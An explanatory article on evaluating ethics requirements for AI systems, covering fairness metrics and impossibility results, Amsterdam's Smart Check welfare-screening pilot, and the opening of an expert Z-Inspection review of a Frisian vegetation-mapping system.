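# Evaluating Ethics Requirements for AI Systems Through Case Studies and Expert Review

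## What an ethics requirement is and what it means to evaluate one

An ethics requirement states what an AI system, or the organisation running it, must do to respect an ethical value such as fairness, privacy or human autonomy, in terms specific enough that someone can check whether it is met. Governments, companies and professional bodies have issued hundreds of guidelines on AI ethics, but most state only general principles. A development team needs something more definite to act on a principle, and an outsider needs it to judge whether the team did so. Evaluating an ethics requirement means gathering evidence on whether a system meets it and whether meeting it benefits the people concerned.

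Much of the vocabulary comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with finding out, writing down and checking what a system has to do. Agbese, Mohanani and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing AI Ethics*, describe ethical requirements as derived from guidelines, principles or codes, much as legal requirements derive from laws. The comparison is limited because no body settles what a disputed principle means the way courts can for a law.

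### From value to criterion

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) points out that an engineer can know that fairness matters and still not know what to build. Several levels of statement lie between a value such as fairness and a decision about what to build. *Implementing AI ethics: the VPCIO model* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) distinguishes the two most abstract levels, defining a value as a desirable state and a principle as a norm that guides action. Below these are the requirement and the criterion, which is the observable test, including any threshold, for whether the requirement is met.

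Take an invented example: an employer uses a tool to screen job applications, and must let rejected applicants contest the result.

| Level | What it is | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A desirable state | Justice: applicants receive fair treatment |
| Principle | A norm that guides action | People affected by an automated decision should have a timely way to challenge it |
| Requirement | A checkable statement of what the system or its operator must do | The employer shall let every applicant whom the tool rejects ask for a review; a recruiter with the power to reverse the rejection shall decide the request and give reasons |
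| Criterion | The observable test | Every rejection notice links to the request form, and at least 95% of requests receive a reasoned decision within ten working days |

The principle in the table follows one that Lu, Zhu and colleagues list under human control of technology in *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022). They treat it as a functional requirement, meaning the system needs a specific function that lets people challenge its output. They class fairness and privacy as qualities of the whole system, like security.

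Each step down the table involves a choice that the step above does not settle. The idea of justice does not imply a limit of ten working days, and a 95% threshold allows one applicant in twenty to wait longer. For this reason, Martin and colleagues prefer graded answers to a plain pass or fail. In the older model they extend, a value such as transparency leads to a broad heading (documentation of how the system operates), then to a question (are the system's characteristics documented?) with up to seven levels of answer. They worked through their own version for a robot that surveys radiological hazards and for a face-swapping program, and argue that any such scheme needs to be adapted to its context.

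CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), makes the last step of the chain a rule. Every requirement in a specification should have acceptance criteria that a person or a machine can later check, and the team should revise or remove any requirement that cannot have them. CSIRO concedes that the rule adds work and is poorly suited to some matters, including human-centred values. Removing requirements is risky because a team that follows the rule strictly may end up with a specification that covers only what it found easy to measure.

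Vague requirements are still a problem. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a loan system whose applicants must be "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". Fair treatment could refer to approval rates, error rates or something else, and "financial background" could include where a person lives, which may stand in for ethnicity. According to the paper, a usable requirement would specify whom it protects, which characteristics the system should not use to tell people apart, which data the system may justifiably use even if outcomes then differ between groups, and which notion of fairness applies.

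The same gap appears in the sample requirements for a driverless car in Guizzardi and Guizzardi (2024), *Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering*. A tester can check that the car stops at a crosswalk whenever a pedestrian is waiting to cross, but would need a further criterion to test "defensive driving behavior", another of the samples.

### The EU expert group's seven requirements

The best-known European list comes from an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements:

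- Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and to supervise the system properly.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system should be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the operator should protect personal data, look after the quality of its data and control who has access to them.
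- Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with an AI system, and should be able to trace its decisions and get an explanation suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to people with disabilities, and its developers should involve those whom it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system should benefit all human beings, future generations included, and be environmentally sustainable.
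- Accountability: someone should answer for the system and its outcomes, auditors should be able to examine it, and people should have accessible redress.

The hiring example falls mainly under accountability because it involves redress, though the recruiter's power to reverse a rejection also belongs to human oversight. By the standard of CSIRO's pattern, all seven are closer to principles than to requirements, since none has a criterion attached. The expert group added questions in 2020 through ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist. EU legislators later cited the seven in the AI Act as non-binding principles.

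The seven requirements can also conflict. Prégent and Grinbaum give the example of audit logs, which strengthen accountability but create a privacy risk. An evaluation that assesses each requirement separately may therefore miss cases where meeting one compromised another.

### How ethics requirements differ from technical ones

Ethics requirements usually lack the features that make conventional requirements easier to evaluate. When a supplier must keep a service available 99.9% of the time, for example, the supplier and customer can agree on what "available" means, the customer who pays also suffers from any outage, and a log records every failure.

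People disagree about what concepts such as fairness mean. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will re-offend. Ramadan and colleagues recount how journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that the program's error rates differed between groups. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the program satisfied other measures, including predictive parity (roughly, that a high-risk label is right equally often for each group). Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, note that enforcing predictive parity between Black and white defendants prevents equal error rates. Further testing could not have resolved the dispute, because the parties disagreed about what to test for.

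The harm also tends to fall on people other than the customer. An employer buys the hiring tool, but its mistakes harm rejected applicants, who have no contract with the supplier. This affects what developers prioritize. Of the 26 AI practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, 16 put functional features ahead of fairness, often because no client had asked for fairness; one called it "a cherry on top of the cake". A system can also wrong someone without causing them any loss. Martin and colleagues imagine a system that filters out an applicant because of gender after the applicant has already lost interest in the job. The system has discriminated even though the applicant loses nothing.

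Finally, much of a requirement's effect appears only in use. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) express requirements as "when, then, unless" rules. They observe that stakeholders may interpret the same value differently and that its implications often emerge only after deployment. Ramadan and colleagues describe how this can happen in a bank. One component uses nationality and place of birth to score the risk of money laundering, as regulation permits. The bank then feeds that score into a second component that sets credit limits, which may disadvantage some nationalities even though the second component never receives nationality as an input. Testing either component alone could easily miss this.

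### Verification, validation and monitoring

Verification means checking that the system does what the written requirement prescribes. For the hiring tool, a tester could run a batch of made-up applications, confirm that every rejection notice contains a working link, and use the request log to count how many decisions arrived within ten working days.

Validation means checking that the written requirement, and the system built to meet it, serve the value and the people the team wrote the requirement for. An evaluator would ask rejected applicants whether they noticed the link, understood the reasons and thought a challenge was worth the trouble. Suppose 400 applicants request a review in one year, all receive a reasoned answer on time, and the recruiter upholds every rejection after a thirty-second glance at the file. The tool would pass verification in full even though the right to contest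 was only a formality.

*Formal Raising* (2026) summarises work by Dennis and colleagues showing that formal verification can prove that an autonomous agent picks the most ethical plan available, as ranked by a specified policy. The proof does not show whether the policy ranks the plans well; that has to be checked by validation.

Monitoring means repeatedly checking that a system in use still meets a requirement. The employer might calculate the ten-day share and the number of reversals every month. A busy recruitment season could triple the number of requests and push the share below 95% without any change to the software. CSIRO therefore links its pattern to another one for continuous checks at runtime.

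### What case studies and expert review can answer

A field case study closely examines one or a few real systems or organisations in their normal setting, using several kinds of evidence. A researcher studying the hiring tool might watch recruiters handle reviews, read the request log, interview applicants and collect the memos in which managers settled on ten days. Such a study is good for answering how and why questions, such as how a requirement changed between policy and software, or why applicants did not use a right they had. It cannot establish how common its findings are elsewhere. Without a comparison, it is also hard to show that the requirement caused any improvement that followed.

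In expert review, people chosen for their knowledge make a structured judgement of a system, its requirements or its outputs. An employment lawyer and a disability adviser could read the hiring requirement before anyone builds the tool, and might notice that an online form shuts out some applicants. They could also grade a sample of the reasons recruiters gave. Experts can judge whether a requirement omits something important, or whether an output meets professional standards. Their review gives little evidence of what applicants do, and its result depends partly on who the experts are.

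Four more terms describe the quality of an evaluation or of the method behind it.

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which assessors agree when they judge the same thing independently. If two lawyers grade the same 100 rejection letters and disagree about half of them, an employer can conclude little from either set of grades.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. For example, the share of reviews completed within ten days measures speed well but fairness poorly, because a careless refusal counts as much as a careful one.

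Usability is how easily the intended users can apply an evaluation method. A checklist that recruiters can complete in an hour without training would rate well on usability.

Effectiveness is the degree to which using a method causes the intended improvement. Showing effectiveness requires a comparison, for example of wrongful rejections at similar employers with and without the checklist.

Raw agreement can flatter assessors, because two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by luck. Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, use a common correction, Cohen's kappa:

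κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each lawyer passes 80 of the 100 letters and they agree on 84. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the letters, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. Agreement of 84%, which may look high, is therefore halfway between the 68% expected by chance and perfect agreement.

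Usability is easy to confuse with effectiveness, but a tool can be pleasant to use without changing how people develop AI. Researchers have mostly studied usability. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations were small qualitative studies of usability in laboratory settings, and most did not consider whether a tool achieved the change in AI development that its designers wanted.

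### Origins and present practice

The practice of writing requirements as statements that can be checked comes from requirements engineering. Safety assurance, as practised in aviation and the car industry, already expected developers to provide evidence of acceptable behaviour both before and after a system enters service. The closest precedent for the expert panel is research ethics review, in which a committee examines a study before it starts and can ask for changes. Financial auditing provided the independent examiner who compares an organisation's records with a stated standard, and ethics-based auditing applies this role to AI. Lu and colleagues' 2022 roadmap combines several of these practices, including ethics committees, internal and external audits, and methods from research on dependable systems.

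Recent studies suggest that practice lags well behind theory. Only three of Boufaied and colleagues' 26 interviewees used explicit fairness metrics. Twelve reported limited or no evaluation of fairness, 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and ten had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One considered a model fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. The study recruited interviewees through personal contacts and an open call on LinkedIn, so the proportions are only indicative, but the interviews show that some practitioners confuse fairness with accuracy. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) attributes underspecified and unverifiable fairness requirements to knowledge of fairness being scattered across law, ethics and engineering.

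Documentation also covers some ethical requirements more than others. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) drew 43 ethical requirements from material that included 26 guidelines and compared them with ten model cards, the standard information sheets that developers publish with AI models. All ten cards covered the quality of data, training or results. Privacy measures rarely appeared, though privacy was a frequent topic in the guidelines. Developers also tended to neglect fairness, user autonomy and explainability.

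*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with ten experts and a survey of 15 practitioners about turning the EU AI Act into testable requirements. Respondents considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no structured way to record its obligations, pass changes on to projects or keep evidence over a system's lifetime. The sample is small, so these findings are only an early indication.

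AI may do some of the drafting. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) had a group of language-model agents, one acting as an ethics advocate, draft requirements in two case studies. The drafts included most of the requirements that researchers had identified in 30-minute interviews and added several relevant ones, but they were unreliable enough that Yamani and colleagues want people to review them.

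## Amsterdam's welfare model: a fairness requirement tested before and during live use

Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was a machine-learning model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tested it on past applications, ran it on live ones in 2023 and stopped in November of that year. Few governments have left such a full record of trying to meet a fairness requirement. The city defined the requirement as a measurable quantity, checked it at several stages, and gave journalists the models, the documentation and aggregate results. Most of the evidence comes from two of the journalists' publications. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is an account by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports of its own methods, and *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare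 AI* (2025) is a Pulitzer Center article produced with MIT Technology Review.

### The goals and the model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening.

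According to internal documents, Amsterdam wanted to use the model to investigate fewer welfare applicants but reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. In one document, the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million annually. Officials had reason to be careful about bias because an algorithm had contributed to a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam itself had also used a scorecard that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

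The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so a reader can see how much each input raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigation.

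The training data were the weakest part of the design. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy". If caseworkers had wrongly given that label to non-Dutch applicants more often, the model would learn to repeat the error. The city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation. In addition, more than half of the training records carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A model trained on such a mix tends to overestimate how often an ordinary application needs investigating, unless someone adjusts the scores or the threshold.

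The label affects the evaluation as well as the training. A flag counts as wrongful only if an investigator later decides that the application did not warrant investigation. If investigators are harsher on one group, they will record some wrongful flags in that group as correct, and the model will look fairer to the group than it is. Choosing a different fairness measure does not remove this problem of construct validity.

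### Four measures, two verdicts

Lighthouse Reports published results for the city's original model by nationality. Its percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 applicants in each group:

| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, though worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
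| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

Adding the rows for applications worth investigating gives a base rate of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Both are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged in practice, so the results may not carry over to everyday applications. The results are still useful for comparing measures, because the four below all use the same counts.

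| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags / whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrongful flags / all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | Wrongful flags / whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrongful flags / everyone not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

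The model treated Dutch applicants worse as measured by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. It treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the other measures, but the size of the gap depended on the measure. The rate of wrongful flags was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants when calculated over the whole group (17.68 / 13.70), but 70% higher when calculated over only the applicants who had given no cause for investigation (43.88 / 25.86).

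The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the harm of being investigated without cause evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on how efficient the predictions were. The false positive share is also more practical, since anyone can calculate it by re-investigating the flagged applications, while the false positive rate also requires reliable information about the unflagged ones.

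However, wrongly flagging an equal share of each group, as the city's criterion required, could still leave non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong more likely to face an investigation than Dutch ones. Suppose the city had cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants. Only 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, compared with 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants, so the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

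*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a fairness measure based on how the system's results are used. Equal miss rates may matter most when a positive result leads to further review, as in a screening test. If it leads to detention, equal false positive rates matter because a mistake deprives someone of liberty. Smart Check doesn't fit neatly into either case, because a positive result led only to further review, but that review was itself a burden.

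### What the impossibility result rules out

Some of these conflicts follow from arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, the re-offending score at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, and set out an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. PPV is precision, the share of flags that are correct, so the false discovery rate is 1 − PPV. FNR is the miss rate, the share of cases worth investigating that the model fails to flag.

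The identity comes from calculating wrongful flags as a share of the whole group in two ways. The first is FPR × (1 − p). The second is the share correctly flagged, p × (1 − FNR), multiplied by the number of wrongful flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by 1 − p gives the identity. For non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, it gives (0.597 / 0.403) × (0.333 / 0.667) × 0.592, or about 0.44, which matches the published rate.

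Now suppose that two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same miss rate. The last two factors are then equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. When base rates differ and the model makes both correct and wrongful flags, the identity therefore rules out equality on all three of precision, false positive rate and miss rate, but allows equality on any two. For COMPAS, equal precision (predictive parity) prevented equal error rates because 51% of Black defendants in the data re-offended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

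*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. It considered two requirements, that a score mean the same thing in each group and that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score regardless of group. Both can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal across groups. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so Amsterdam's caseworkers faced the same constraint as the model.

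Lighthouse Reports go further than the theorem. They write that reducing bias by the false positive rate "will invariably result in greater bias" by the false discovery rate, the share flagged, or both, if base rates differ. The Amsterdam figures themselves supply a counterexample. Imagine that the city had cancelled one in four flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. (It would have had to use nationality to do so, which raises problems of its own, but the arithmetic is what matters here.)

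| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | After cancelling a quarter of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Miss rate | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Four gaps would shrink and none would grow, but the model would miss 56% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, up from 41%. The theorem implies that, with miss rates equal, the city could not have closed the remaining gaps in both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate.

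How much this matters depends on how large a difference is acceptable. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in the false positive rate may be acceptable in some settings. In analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, they found that many models come close to equality on all three quantities if a small margin is allowed, even when base rates differ moderately. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that approximate fairness also has limits, because as the margin shrinks towards zero, either the base rates must converge or prediction must become nearly perfect. A city that sets its margin in advance can calculate whether the requirement is feasible before it builds anything.

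### Experts approved and recipients objected

Before the city tested the model, its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte each approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, lists assessments of data protection and human rights.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their representatives, disagreed. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer variables and exclude some that could introduce bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to drop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was "disproportionate".

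The council's objection does not depend on the exact 3% figure, which measures what Smart Check was looking for only indirectly, because an application can be worth investigating without being fraudulent. The council questioned whether the city should score all applicants at all, and an equal false positive share does not settle that. In the terms used earlier, the city was verifying a requirement whose validity had been rejected by the people it was meant to protect. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have backed the project because its members were too emotional about the benefit system and feared another scandal. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later described the council's contribution as "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm.

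Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, pointed out that correcting bias against people with a migration background in general would not guarantee fair treatment of women with a migration background, or of such women in particular postal codes. The number of these combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added, and each contains fewer people, which makes bias harder to detect.

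### Testing without consequences for applicants

The city ran the original model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications and decided which flags were justified. The results had no effect on the applicants, so this expert review of the model's outputs let the city find errors on real applications before they could harm anyone.

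The test found serious disparities. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which the Pulitzer Center article describes as rare. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did. With this baseline, the city could see that the model would replace one pattern of bias with another, which it could not have learned from testing the model alone.

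Re-investigating flagged applications reveals wrongful flags but gives no new information about applications the model did not flag. For those, the analysis relied on the original caseworkers' view that no investigation was needed. The evidence for the miss rate, and to some extent for the false positive rate, is therefore weaker than the evidence for the measure the city had chosen.

### Reweighting the training data

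To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among applicants who were not investigation worthy, it did the reverse.

Suppose, for example, that the training data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are labelled investigation worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have 50 weighted positive cases. Weighting the other 60 Western applicants by 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western applicants by 1.25 gives each group 50 negative cases as well. Nationality and label are then unrelated in the weighted data, so features that merely stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

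The method worked as the city wanted, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In de Koning's view, the fairness result allowed the project to continue.

Results on other measures were less favourable. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The city had not tried to correct the difference between men and women, and Lighthouse Reports found that it remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage increased after reweighting. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed.

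### The live pilot

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total. (The register entry gives the period as April to July.) This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model missed all its goals. The number of investigations rose instead of falling as intended, and investigations were about as likely to find a problem as they had been when caseworkers made the decisions. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with applicants of Dutch nationality now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men.

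Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was probably too low, because the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Raising the threshold would have been a simple fix. The journalists found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may account for some of the 22% relative difference, and how likely that is depends on the counts behind it. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about one time in thirty. The three-month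 pilot was long enough to show that the model flagged too many people, but it was short for settling questions about subgroups.

### How the city lost its comparison

During the earlier tests, the city could compare the model's errors with those of its caseworkers. It could not do this in the pilot, because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection. Nobody recorded which applications caseworkers would have flagged in the same months, so the city had to compare the pilot with older figures.

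The sources differ somewhat on the role people played. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application that the model scored. The Algorithm Register entry describes one enforcement employee who checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second who investigated it, and a third who made the decision. These checks protected applicants, but a person who already knows the model's advice does not provide an independent judgement to compare it with. The city saw a risk that staff would trust the model too much, and drew up work instructions and training to prevent this.

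The missing comparison matters most for explaining the reversed bias. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, a pattern resembling the one the city had earlier found among its caseworkers. Reweighting may have overcorrected. The applicants of summer 2023 may also have differed from earlier ones, or investigators, who decided which flags were wrongful, may have treated the groups differently. If the city had left a random share of applications to caseworkers, it could have checked whether the same pattern appeared without the model.

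### Why the city stopped, and what people concluded

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. De Koning said more cautiously that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

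The people involved drew conflicting lessons. Bodaar thought that perhaps the city had started with too complicated a system, or that it was too early to use AI this way. De Zwart argued that the city had applied every recommended tool of responsible AI to an idea that was wrong from the start, because it judged citizens by data about past behaviour. On this view, further testing would not have addressed the problem. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that careful protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified. Council members learned of the project only in March 2023, years after work on it began.

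Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates thought the real problems were the cost of living, the burden of paperwork and the city's distrust of recipients.

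The evidence supports the decision to stop using that version of the model, which had failed on both efficiency and fairness. It is much weaker evidence that such models cannot be made fair. A higher threshold, a longer trial and a group of applications left to caseworkers might have led to a different result. Those changes would not have addressed the main objections from de Zwart and the Participation Council, which did not depend on the error rates.

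### Limits of the journalists' analysis

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. This precedent is useful because independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are still comparatively few, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency.

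The arrangement required Lighthouse Reports to trust the city, which could have supplied wrong or invented numbers. The journalists saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were the same.

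The journalists also could not examine how the model treated migrant women as a group, because the city supplied separate results for each of eight characteristics, including gender, Dutch citizenship and parenthood. De Zwart's concern about combined characteristics therefore remains untested.

### What the city has done since

In October 2023, the municipality wrote to the city's audit office that it was well aware of the risk of bias in algorithms but opposed a ban on them (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). But in March 2025, Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again.

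Amsterdam also planned to examine bias in its human process. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council from mid-2024, announces a trial in which enforcement staff would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks show how often errors occur in each group regardless of whom staff tend to suspect, which is information that Smart Check's training data lacked. An earlier draft contained a note about possibly citing the analysis that followed the Smart Check pilot, but the later draft does not mention that analysis. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

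Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the model as out of use. But it still lists more equal treatment of almost all groups and better selection than staff could manage as advantages of the model. Both statements date from before the pilot, which contradicted them.

According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, Amsterdam began using an algorithm in July 2025 to identify requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, with a staff member making the final decision. De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The tax tool only partly addresses this question because it helps people who have already submitted a request.

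## The province of Fryslân's nature mapping: review by a panel from many disciplines

The Dutch province of Fryslân, also known as Friesland, had a prototype that mapped vegetation from satellite images. Amsterdam knew which value it wanted to protect and could express it as a number, but in Fryslân it was not obvious which ethical requirements the system might breach. From May 2022 to January 2023, a panel of ecologists, computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists examined the prototype using Z-Inspection, a form of expert review by deliberation. In this process, experts from different fields study one AI system in its setting, ask for evidence, and discuss the system with each other before agreeing on a list of ethical issues.

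Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment*, give the fullest account. The 24 authors include staff of the province, members of the Z-Inspection network and staff of Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of IT specialists in the Dutch Interior Ministry. (The OECD's *Assessment for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it a six-month pilot, though the dates it gives are longer than that.)

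### A map of grass on the heath

The province has a legal duty to monitor biodiversity in its nature areas. Ecologists do this on foot, about once every ten or twelve years. That is slow for heathland, where nitrogen pollution helps grasses crowd out the heather. These grasses now spread two to four times as fast as in the 1950s. The province therefore commissioned a company to build a system that tracks two of them, purple moor-grass and wavy hair-grass.

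The system uses deep learning, in which a neural network with several layers learns patterns from examples. These examples came from vegetation maps drawn by ecologists. For every square of 10 by 10 metres, the network reads a year's sequence of satellite measurements at different wavelengths and assigns one of six grades, from no grass to 70–100% grass. The province's criterion was above 80% accuracy in detecting whether the two grasses were present, judged against the latest vegetation maps.

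### Z-Inspection step by step

The process began when a team of computer scientists tried to apply the EU expert group's guidelines to a real system, according to *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023). They found that they could judge the system's technology but not its field of use or the dilemmas it raised, so they recruited people who could. The network now has more than 100 experts in 40 countries, according to Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, a European Commission page that draws on interviews with the network's founder and two Dutch participants. The assessors are unpaid volunteers.

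One issue in Fryslân was whether the province might use the maps in decisions about individuals, such as a farmer's application for a permit to expand. This issue illustrates each step.

The panel first agrees on the scope and checks for conflicts of interest. It settles who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and how to treat trade secrets. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people, including technical, legal and domain experts, ethicists and representatives of users. In Fryslân, the province's staff took part, while the company that built the system answered technical questions but had no seat on the panel. The panel decided to assess the mapping and not the nitrogen policy behind it, though members were often tempted to assess the policy too. It assumed that the maps would inform nature management and reports to the EU, and noted that their use in decisions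 about individuals was an open question.

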